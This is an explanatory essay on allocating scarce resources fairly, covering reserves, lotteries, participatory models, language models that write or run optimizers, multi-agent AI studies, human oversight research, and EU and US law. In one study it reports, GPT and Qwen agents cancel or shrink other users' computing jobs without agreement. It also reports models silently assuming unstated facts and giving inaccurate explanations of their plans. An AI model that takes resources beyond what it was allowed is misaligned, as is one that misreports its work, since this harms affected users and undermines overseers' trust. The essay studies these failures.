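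All three policies fit the announcement "40% reserved for disadvantaged areas." Such ambiguity has misled people in practice. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) describes the case of Boston's schools, where the way the system worked unintentionally eliminated, in effect, a priority for neighbourhood children from 2005 until 2013, when the city officially dropped the priority in the name of transparency.

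Patients who qualify for several categories create another difficulty. Suppose one course of treatment is reserved for older people and another for health workers. An older nurse qualifies for both, and a retired teacher only for the first. If the nurse takes the older people's course, the teacher gets nothing and the other course goes unused. Aziz and Brandl designed a rule that treats as many eligible patients as possible while respecting each category's ranking. Under their rule, nobody gains by hiding that they qualify for a category, but people can still falsely claim to qualify, so officials have to check eligibility.

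Reserves can also waste supplies over time if the people they are for don't turn up. *Fair Healthcare Rationing to Maximize Dynamic Utilities* (Ganesh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023) therefore matches doses each day to the people available that day. It gives each person a priority value that shrinks by a fixed factor for every day of delay. If each day's delay cuts the value by 10%, the paper's basic method achieves at least 53% of what a planner who knew everyone's future availability could. In the paper's experiments, the method did almost as well as that planner.

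The National Academies recommended reserves for COVID-19 vaccines, and several US jurisdictions used them, including Tennessee with its 10% reserve. Sönmez also reports that the approach influenced the allocation of COVID-19 treatments in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, and Oregon's guidance for crisis care after the pandemic. These adoptions are good evidence that officials find reserves usable, but they don't establish how much reserves changed who got treated. That depends on the order in which the reserve categories are filled and on how many of the intended patients would have qualified anyway.

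### Why not draw lots?

Any set of categories still needs a rule for ranking the people within each one. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a strict order among people of the same age and vulnerability is neither clear nor desirable. A lottery can rank them without inventing a difference between them.

A lottery saves fewer lives on average than choosing the patient most likely to survive, and the loss grows with the difference between the patients' chances. Suppose two people need one ventilator, and their chances of surviving with it are 80% and 40%. Choosing the first saves 0.8 lives on average, and a coin toss saves 0.6. A weighted lottery that gives the first person two chances in three saves 0.67. If the chances were 60% and 59%, a coin toss would lose only half a percentage point. Triage predictions are often poor enough that a lottery would lose little. At the St. Louis hospitals, where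 SOFA did barely better than chance, a lottery would have saved almost as many lives as ranking patients by their scores.

Lotteries also weaken the incentive to game a score. On a ranked list, a hospital that inflates a patient's score from 30.0 to 30.1 points can move that patient past everyone in between. In a lottery weighted by points, the same change would improve the patient's odds by about a third of a percent. And when a committee can't agree on how to rank two groups, it can give them equal chances rather than present a ranking it didn't agree on.

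The main argument against lotteries is that they ignore information about who can't wait, even when that information is good, as it is for livers. It seems best to use lotteries for close cases, with officials defining "close" in advance. That definition is also a value choice, but a committee can discuss it in ordinary terms, such as a difference of one year of life or five percentage points in the chance of survival.

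### Letting the people affected vote

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food to organizations that serve people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each helped build a model of their own views on who should receive donations. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, poverty and time since their last donation, and a program fitted a formula to their answers. Participants could also write explicit rules, then choose whichever model represented them better. For each new donation, the models vote on the participants' behalf.

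The votes use the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a ranking. Suppose there are three possible recipients, and a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1:

| Model | Pantry (nearby) | Shelter | School (far away, poorest area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organization | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

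The shelter wins, although only one model puts it first. If donors' and volunteers' votes counted double, the pantry would win by 8 points to 7. Participation therefore solves only part of the weighting problem, because someone still has to decide how much each group's vote should count.

Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident their models represented their beliefs. The process led people to see the procedure as fairer, improved how the food was distributed, and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small, cooperative organization. Participants might have behaved differently if they had expected to lose from an honest answer, as patients competing for a liver could.

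People's stated preferences can also be unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people were asked the same questions about who should get a kidney on different occasions, some of their answers changed. A designer can repeat questions, average over many people, and leave close calls to a lottery. These steps don't correct prejudice, which can be stable. In the UK survey on livers, most respondents accepted lower priority for patients who were predicted not to take their medication, and a model trained on such answers would apply that judgement in every decision.

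Officials can choose which features people may weigh. This rules out a direct penalty for race, for example, but a permitted feature such as past medical spending can act as a proxy for race, as the audit of the American care algorithm showed. Before anyone uses the learned weights, designers can run them on real cases and check who loses. If the public's weights conflict with the law or with basic equality, officials should override them openly and accept that the result is no longer simply what the public asked for.

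### A short menu of plans

People may not need to agree on a single formula. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute small portfolios of policies. For every formula in a family that runs from the utilitarian sum to maximin, at least one policy in the portfolio must score close to the best possible.

The two clinics that share 100 doses show how this works. To compare plans across different values of alpha, convert each plan's score into the equal amount of health at both clinics that would be just as good. At an alpha of 2, the best plan is worth 80.4 units at each clinic by this measure, and a 50/50 split is worth 75, or 93% of the best. Over every alpha from zero to infinity, the guarantees are:

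| Plans on the menu | Lowest share of the best score, using the best plan on the menu |
|---|---|
| 50/50 split only | 67% |
| All doses to A; 50/50 split; 25 to A and 75 to B | 89% |

Three plans are therefore enough to come within 11% of the best score for anyone whose values fit the family. The people in charge can debate three outcomes without choosing an alpha. This is easier than reading a whole trade-off frontier, especially with dozens of parties instead of two.

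A menu of plans still depends on hidden choices. It includes only plans produced by the chosen family of formulas, and they all use the modeler's measure of benefit. Decision-makers may also favor the middle plan, so whoever chooses the most extreme plans could influence the decision. Still, it is easier to object to every plan on a menu of three than to a single recommendation.

### Does openness damage trust?

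All these methods require institutions to say publicly who will go without, and Calabresi and Bobbitt's account of tragic choices suggests why they might prefer not to. A hospital that publishes a triage rule tells some patients in advance that they come last. The two hospitals that withdrew their triage protocols in 2020 evidently found this exposure difficult. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people may react angrily, at least when a published formula weighs lives against money.

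A rough comparison of the lung and liver scores supports regular checks on who gains and loses more strongly than it supports publication alone. OPTN published its lung weights and corrected the type O error within months, while the UK's liver score was harder for patients to check and took years to correct. But OPTN credits its routine monitoring, not public complaints, for catching the error, and the liver problem may have been harder to diagnose.

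Neither case measured trust directly, but the dispute over distance suggests that people can accept a published rule and still lose confidence in how officials change it. Opponents' letters asked the board to restore the old weights, and much of their anger was about process: the emergency vote, the overruled committee and the chance to comment only after the change had taken effect. At a board meeting in June 2026, a member also raised a concern about the website, asking why no new public comments had appeared since 22 May. An official explained that a fault in the page was hiding them (OPTN, 2026).

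## What changes when AI models write or run the optimizer?

The lung committee could argue over percentages because it could see them, but a planner who uses a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, may never see a formula. The planner types a request in ordinary words, and the language model writes the mathematical program, runs it and reports a plan. This lets people use optimization without being able to write such programs themselves. But ordinary requests leave out much of what an optimizer needs, so the language model has to ask the planner for the missing details or fill them in itself.

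### One request, two programs

Suppose a relief agency has 100 kits after an earthquake, each enough for one family. A town of 90 families has gone without supplies for one day, and a mountain village of 40 families has gone without for four. Delivery costs $5 per kit to the town and $20 to the village. The planner types, "Send the relief stock where it does most good."

Let *t* be the number of kits for the town and *v* the number for the village. Any plan must keep *t* at or below 90, *v* at or below 40, and their sum at or below 100. The request doesn't define "good", so a language model could reasonably write either of these objectives:

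- Cost program: minimize 5*t* + 20*v* + 50 × (130 − *t* − *v*), which is the delivery cost plus a $50 penalty for each family without a kit.
- Waiting program: maximize *t* + 4*v*, which weights each family by the days it has gone without supplies.

| | Cost program | Waiting program |
|---|---|---|
| Kits to the town | 90 | 60 |
| Kits to the village | 10 | 40 |
| Families supplied | 100 | 100 |
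| Families left without | 30 in the village | 30 in the town |
| Delivery cost | $650 | $1,100 |

The cost program saves $450, which could pay for the next delivery. The waiting program helps the people who have waited longest. If the language model's report included only the fact that the plan supplied 100 families, the planner couldn't tell which program the model had written.

The cost program also relies on a $50 penalty that the planner never mentioned. If the penalty were $15, less than the cost of a delivery to the village, the village would get nothing and ten kits would stay in the depot. The village would also get nothing if the language model excluded places without a recent road report.

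A human modeler would face the same gaps. But when a language model writes the program, it's possible that no person chooses the $50 or even reads it.

### Do models ask about the gaps?

Early systems for turning text into optimization programs, such as OptiMUS in 2024, mostly worked from complete problem descriptions. By 2026, researchers were building systems that handle more of the job, such as ORPilot, which interviews the user, collects data, writes the code and runs it. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests the related skill of deriving or predicting from text and data the numbers a program needs.

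In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice what a request leaves out. They took 100 complete optimization problems and hid some of the facts about the objective, constraints or assumptions, such as whether unmet demand carries a penalty. The model could question a simulated user, who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, and then had to declare itself ready to write the program.

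Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the four models, but it uncovered all the important hidden facts in only 58% of runs. The other three, including GPT-5.5, did so in 43% to 51%. In every ten runs, the models treated a hidden fact as settled without checking it four to seven times, depending on the model and the question format. Newer models may do better.

With one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ORPilot's interview method cut silent assumptions from 0.68 to 0.27 per run. Ge and colleagues also designed a method that keeps a running list of unresolved gaps. In a multiple-choice format, it raised the success rate from 51% to 68%, but it asked about ten questions per run instead of two or three. Ten questions seem reasonable for a rule that a hospital will use for years, but they might be too many for a relief worker with a truck waiting.

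A model's unstated assumptions can be hard to spot because they look sensible. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that when numbers were missing from test problems, OpenAI's o-series models made up reasonable ones. After checking these values by hand, the researchers used them to repair the problems. Another test problem called for a plan that minimized costs and maximized the area covered, but didn't specify how to trade one against the other. *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (2026) lists more obvious model errors, such as ignored constraints and programs that minimize what they should maximize.

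A system that asks users for missing numbers may still produce the wrong plan. *SAILOR* (2026) describes a method that asks for values such as costs and penalties. The paper measures success by whether the program's best score is close to that of the program the user intended, but acknowledges that matching scores don't guarantee matching plans. Suppose two clinics each want all ten available doses. If the first clinic's patients have a weight of 2 and the second's a weight of 1, the first clinic gets every dose and the score is 20. If the model swaps the weights, the score is still 20, but the second clinic gets every dose.

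No published test seems to measure whether language models add fairness terms that nobody asked for, or leave them out when they matter. The benchmark from Ge and colleagues comes closest, but it can only hide facts that were in the original problem, so a model is not penalized for failing to ask about fairness if that problem never mentioned it. A direct test could give models many requests like the relief example and count how often their programs protected the people who would otherwise get least.

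### How do models divide things themselves?

Researchers have more often asked language models to make the allocation themselves. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten small problems that people had already answered in an earlier study. They asked each model 100 times for the fairest division. In one problem, three people value three goods differently, and there are also 5 units of money to share:

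| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Person 1 gets good 1, Person 2 gets good 2 and the money, and Person 3 gets good 3, everyone ends up with 45. The total is 135. The maximum is 140, but reaching it requires giving Person 3 two goods and Person 1 none. About 55% of people proposed the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

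Some of the models chose differently when given a menu of divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. This suggests that part of the difficulty was finding the equal division. The models described handing out goods one by one to whoever valued them most, a procedure that rarely leads to equality. An optimizer can do that search, so a model that gives it the right goal might produce fairer plans than the model could alone. But Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal division even when it was on the menu.

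Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models hand out tasks to a group of 12 smaller AI models. They counted receiving a task as a benefit, and compared the language models with some simple rules:

| Who or what assigned the tasks | Equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) | Return on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Rule favouring whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
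| Rule favouring the best past returns | 0.25 | 122.2 |
| The 20 language models | 0.42–0.64 | 34.9–69.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models were strongly utilitarian. The table supports a less favorable conclusion, because every model allocated less equally than random choice, yet even the most efficient got only 57% of the return of a simple rule. The recipients were also AI models, so this is weak evidence about how language models would treat people.

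Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients. Each model played one of four pirates dividing treasure and judged its own share, in the same situations that 150 people had faced. People called their share acceptable 73% of the time, but kept it only 31% of the time when they could swap with another pirate. GPT-5.6-Terra called its share acceptable 30% of the time and kept it 26% of the time when it could swap.

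So this newer model was much stricter than people about what counted as an acceptable share. The earlier finding that models tolerated inequality as planners can still hold, because judging one's own share is a different task. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the models' standard of fairness depended mainly on how the question was posed. A model might therefore apply one standard when a hospital asks whether each patient's treatment is acceptable and another when it asks whether two patients should trade places.

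### Who would a language model give the kidney to?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' choices between invented patients with people's choices. In one experiment, 289 people judged every pairing of eight patients who differed in age, drinking and health. People usually cared more about age than drinking, but might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These four models behaved like an optimizer that gives one feature so much weight that the others can't outweigh it.

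The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 14 other pairs, people chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. Given the option of tossing a coin, people used it fairly regularly, but the models rarely did. These differences would matter most in close cases, such as the two infants in the neonatal survey whose life expectancies differed by a year.

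Consistency has some value, since a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. But if many hospitals used the same model, the same kind of patient would lose every time.

Training one small model on 3,960 decisions by 132 people raised its accuracy at predicting their other decisions from 58% to 77%. Models trained on data that included coin tosses began to toss coins too, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice. Han and colleagues had less success with similar training, which mostly taught one model to repeat the most common answer. All of these choices were stylized, so they don't show what a model would do in a real kidney program, where medical rules apply and a doctor checks the result.

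### When a model writes the priorities for a health program

Suppose a health program's staff can call only a few members each week, and software picks the people a call would help most. The software's objective, called a reward function, sets how much weight the software gives to each person's well-being. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) introduced the idea of having a language model write this function from a plain-language request, such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries."

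For example, say a call would raise the chance of doing well by 30 percentage points for Ana, who has a low income, and by 50 for Ben, who doesn't. Ben gets the call if everyone counts equally, but if the language model doubles the reward for people with low incomes, Ana's gain counts as 60 and she gets it instead. If most university graduates in the program have higher incomes, graduates as a group will also get fewer calls, although the request never mentioned education.

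Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found this kind of shift in their simulations. When they asked the earlier system to prioritize people with low incomes, the benefits to highly educated people fell. When a request named two groups, the system sometimes strongly favoured one of them. It also sometimes picked a function when another would have helped one group more without helping the other less.

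Their alternative separates writing the functions from choosing one. A language model writes many candidates, a scoring program estimates how well each one serves each part of the request, and the user decides how to combine the scores. Suppose the request is to prioritize older people and people with low incomes:

| Candidate | Score for older people | Score for low incomes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
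|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 2 | **52** | 100 | 2 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 45 | **450** | 15 |
| Z | 18 | 17 | 35 | 306 | **17** |

The utilitarian sum selects X, proportional fairness (the highest product) selects Y, and maximin selects Z. In the experiments, this approach led to more balanced functions than letting the language model choose, and the user could see which rule was used. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) instead trains the language model itself to turn stated priorities into better functions.

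The scores in the table measure fairness between the parts of a request, not between people. The table has no column for graduates, so a candidate that took every call away from them could still win. Verma and colleagues let users add a clause that protects the existing distribution across a feature such as education, but users have to think to add it.

### One agent or many?

AI models can also run an allocation as agents, which take actions such as booking appointments or starting computer jobs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everyone with a team that had one agent per person. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a shared resource that couldn't satisfy everyone.

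One setting was a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. The table shows how often agents managed both when the facts about the urgent patient arrived over several calls:

| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
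| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When teams of Opus 5 agents failed an urgent patient, they usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. In both cases, routine patients kept their places and urgent patients bore the shortage, although nobody had asked the agents to put routine patients first.

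Clearer instructions largely solved the problem. The researchers told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish booking before ending the call. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams, above the 84.3% for a single agent without these instructions. Much of the original gap came from how the agents set priorities and followed through.

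In another setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single agent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

GPT and Qwen agents also took resources from other users by cancelling or shrinking their jobs without agreement, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. A Claude model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so anyone who looked only at the total would usually have preferred the runs in which agents took resources from other users.

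Adding a lead agent that directed the rest improved results at every team size. But whoever writes the lead's instructions then decides whose jobs matter most. Sharing information can't always replace a lead. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. After learning that one service could handle more work, they could all crowd into it and leave the other idle.

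### Who checks that the whole system is safe?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents with a common goal, unlike those in the clinic, which each worked for a different person. The researchers asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. In the test, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

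These goals conflict. Catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The budget covers only 14, so even perfect diagnosis would leave half of the people with sepsis untreated. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to miss each one.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how a team running on it will behave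 on another.

The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on patient data, to notice missed cases, or to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. That is a statistical association, but an experiment also supports this explanation. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's code, raised teams' scores by 26 points on average.

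Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety document from the manager. The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The remedy also requires someone to decide what "safe" means when the budget can't cover everyone.

### Can a language model explain the plan?

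The model that wrote the relief agency's cost program could also write the waiting program, run both and list which families would go without under each. Few planners would have time to do this by hand for every request. The model could also list the assumptions behind each program, including the $50 penalty. *SemOPT* (2026), for example, already instructs the model to state its implicit constraints and key assumptions before it writes any formulas. But the example in its instructions is that a quantity can't be negative, so a planner who wants assumptions about people should ask for them specifically.

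Explanations are less dependable when a language model works them out alone. Hosseini and Khanna found that their models often compared numbers incorrectly, misused definitions of fairness, or described an objective other than the one they were supposed to pursue. A planner who read such an explanation could wrongly believe that the plan protected the worst-off.

Researchers have had better results explaining plans when software that can analyse the program supplies the reasons and the language model only puts them into words. OptiGuide, a system from 2023, answered simple what-if questions about a plan. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to harder questions about the effects of changing constraints and other parts of a program. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) tested explanations for several kinds of plan, including recommended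 courses for university students. On its own, the language model tended to give incorrect or uninformative explanations. Its explanations were more complete and easier to read when other software worked out the reasons for the plan from the constraints and gave it a map of them. The method was usually fast enough for a live conversation, but the researchers had not yet tested whether students found the explanations useful.

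A planner can check some explanations by changing the cause they give and rerunning the program. Suppose the model's explanation is that the village got only ten kits because delivery there is expensive. If the planner lowers the village's delivery cost to $4, the cost program allocates all 40 kits to the village, so the explanation is correct. But the explanation leaves out that the program didn't account for how long each family had been waiting, and the planner would have to ask about that separately.

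## Does human review catch these choices?

Institutions often respond to worries about an optimizer by promising human review. The reviewer might approve the objective in advance, override individual decisions, or monitor how different groups fare. Each job requires different information, and a reviewer who sees only the optimizer's recommendations can easily miss the value choice behind them.

### A shipping list without the Hills

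Suppose a health agency has 1,000 home oxygen machines to lend for the winter, and 1,400 people in three areas need one. Engineers can install a machine immediately in the City, but installation takes 9 days on the Coast and 27 days in the Hills. So over 90 days, every 100 machines prevent 20 hospital admissions in the City, 18 on the Coast and 14 in the Hills. The program allocates the machines to prevent as many admissions as possible.

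| | City | Coast | Hills | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who need a machine | 700 | 350 | 350 | – |
| The program's plan | 700 | 300 | 0 | 194 |
| Best plan that meets half of each area's need | 650 | 175 | 175 | 186 |
| Equal fill rates | 500 | 250 | 250 | 180 |

The shipping list has 700 machines for the City and 300 for the Coast. The Hills don't appear on it, because nothing is going there.

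Someone approving the objective needs to know what it counts, over what period and whom it leaves out. They also need to compare a trial plan with an alternative. Otherwise, they could approve "prevent as many admissions as possible" without realizing that it leaves the Hills with nothing, and that meeting half of each area's need would mean only eight more admissions. The period affects this comparison. If the machines stayed for 360 days and worked equally well throughout, equal fill rates would still mean 14 more admissions, but out of 794 prevented instead of 194.

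A reviewer who overrides individual decisions needs facts about the patient that the program lacks, and needs to know who would lose the machine instead. Each delivery looks defensible by itself because a machine prevents slightly more admissions on the Coast than in the Hills. A reviewer could therefore approve all 1,000 deliveries without noticing that the program consistently favors the Coast.

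Someone monitoring results needs to know how many people in each group needed a machine, how ill they were and what happened to those who went without. Delivery records contain none of this for the Hills. Even good monitoring finds a problem only after people have borne the shortage, and correcting it can take a long time, as it did for cancer patients under the UK's liver allocation scheme.

### Do people correct faulty recommendations?

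Most of the research is about single decisions, and it suggests that people often follow bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. These were their rates of correct diagnosis:

| Help from an AI model | Correct diagnoses |
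|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Deliberately biased model | 61.7% |
| Deliberately biased model, with an explanation | 64.0% |

One bias was to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. This is hard to spot in a single case, because many 80-year-olds with breathing trouble do have pneumonia, but it would be much easier to spot in a table of predictions sorted by age. The explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, barely helped.

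Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors offered sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The study included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

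These experiments tested errors of fact. A European Commission study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to who loses out. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI program. They were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have followed the advice because they thought that was their job.

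Overrides have helped in some real decisions. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and the workers reduced it to 9. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller gap alone doesn't show that the decisions were better.

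The workers had an advantage because they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account. Many reviewers, such as someone checking a list of oxygen deliveries, have no such independent source of information.

Overrides can also add bias. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override this default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

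*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that letting merchants at a car parts retailer override the software reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which past data are a weaker guide, but hurt with mature products. This is good evidence about profit, but it can't show whether overrides helped customers whose needs the software undervalued. Similarly, an override that sent a machine to the Hills would look like a mistake to anyone who counted only admissions.

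Together, the studies support using overrides to correct errors about individuals if reviewers have their own information and someone checks the pattern of their overrides. They give little reason to expect reviewers to notice a bad objective. They also don't test the approval stage, so it's uncertain how often managers would object to a formula even if they saw who would lose.

### From a person to an institution

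Ben Green made a well-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and leaving front-line staff to take the blame. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

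The Commission's experiment has since strengthened the first part of this argument, though the workers in the Allegheny studies did catch errors. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux builds on the critique and recommends rules for the overseers, such as limited terms and collective decisions.

Green's proposal suits allocation models well because it focuses on the objective rather than on single decisions. The proposal still depends on someone having the power to say no, and the residents who reportedly warned Stanford about its vaccine list didn't have that power.

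### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Qazi and colleagues' results suggest that being aware of this bias may not be enough.

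Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and several involve deciding who goes short. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

- dividing limited hours of home care among people who qualify;
- ranking emergency calls by urgency and sending responders;
- setting the order of patients in an emergency department, without making a clinical assessment;
- recommending where to send crews and equipment during a wildfire.

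A system isn't exempt from the rules just because a person makes the final decision. The wildfire example explicitly covers software that only supports staff. Draft guidelines on the high-risk category don't exempt such systems either, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, the law firm Garrigues reported. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Some older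 systems will also have a grace period, whose scope the amendment clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 14 mostly concerns a system's output, so an agency could comply by giving trained staff a list of deliveries and a stop button. Article 27 comes closer to requiring a review of the objective. Public bodies and some private ones must identify, before they first use a high-risk system, the groups it is likely to affect and the harms those groups might suffer. They don't have to compare the plan with another one.

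The amendment may also help with monitoring. Auditors need sensitive data to compare results by ethnicity or disability, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias.

### Is an optimizer an AI system?

These duties apply only to software that counts as an "AI system", and many allocation programs might not. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimization or to speed up traditional optimization methods. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. But the guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and give minimizing a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective.

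The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the guidelines contradict the Act and that logistic regression, a common way of predicting risk, should count as an AI system when it informs decisions about people.

The law is least likely to cover simple formulas. Software that allocates vaccine by adult population, or adds up a few points for age and job, may fall outside it because the software executes rules that people wrote. Such software can still determine who goes short as completely as a learned model does. A hospital could avoid the law by replacing a learned triage model with a cruder points system.

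### The American rule on patient care tools

The main US rule avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the technology used. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, such as a triage flowchart on paper. According to the same document, federal enforcement during the pandemic led six states to revise their triage plans.

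*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department, explains that the general ban on discrimination took effect on 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The letter suggests letting staff override a tool and auditing its performance in real use, but requires neither.

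The duty to search for these inputs would not have caught the American care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because that algorithm did not use race. The general ban could still apply, but someone would first have to find the disparity, which requires an audit by group.

The tools rule remains in force. A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions survive. Enforcement on race may still weaken, because in July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintentional "disparate impact" under Title VI, an older civil rights law covering race, color and national origin. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intent.

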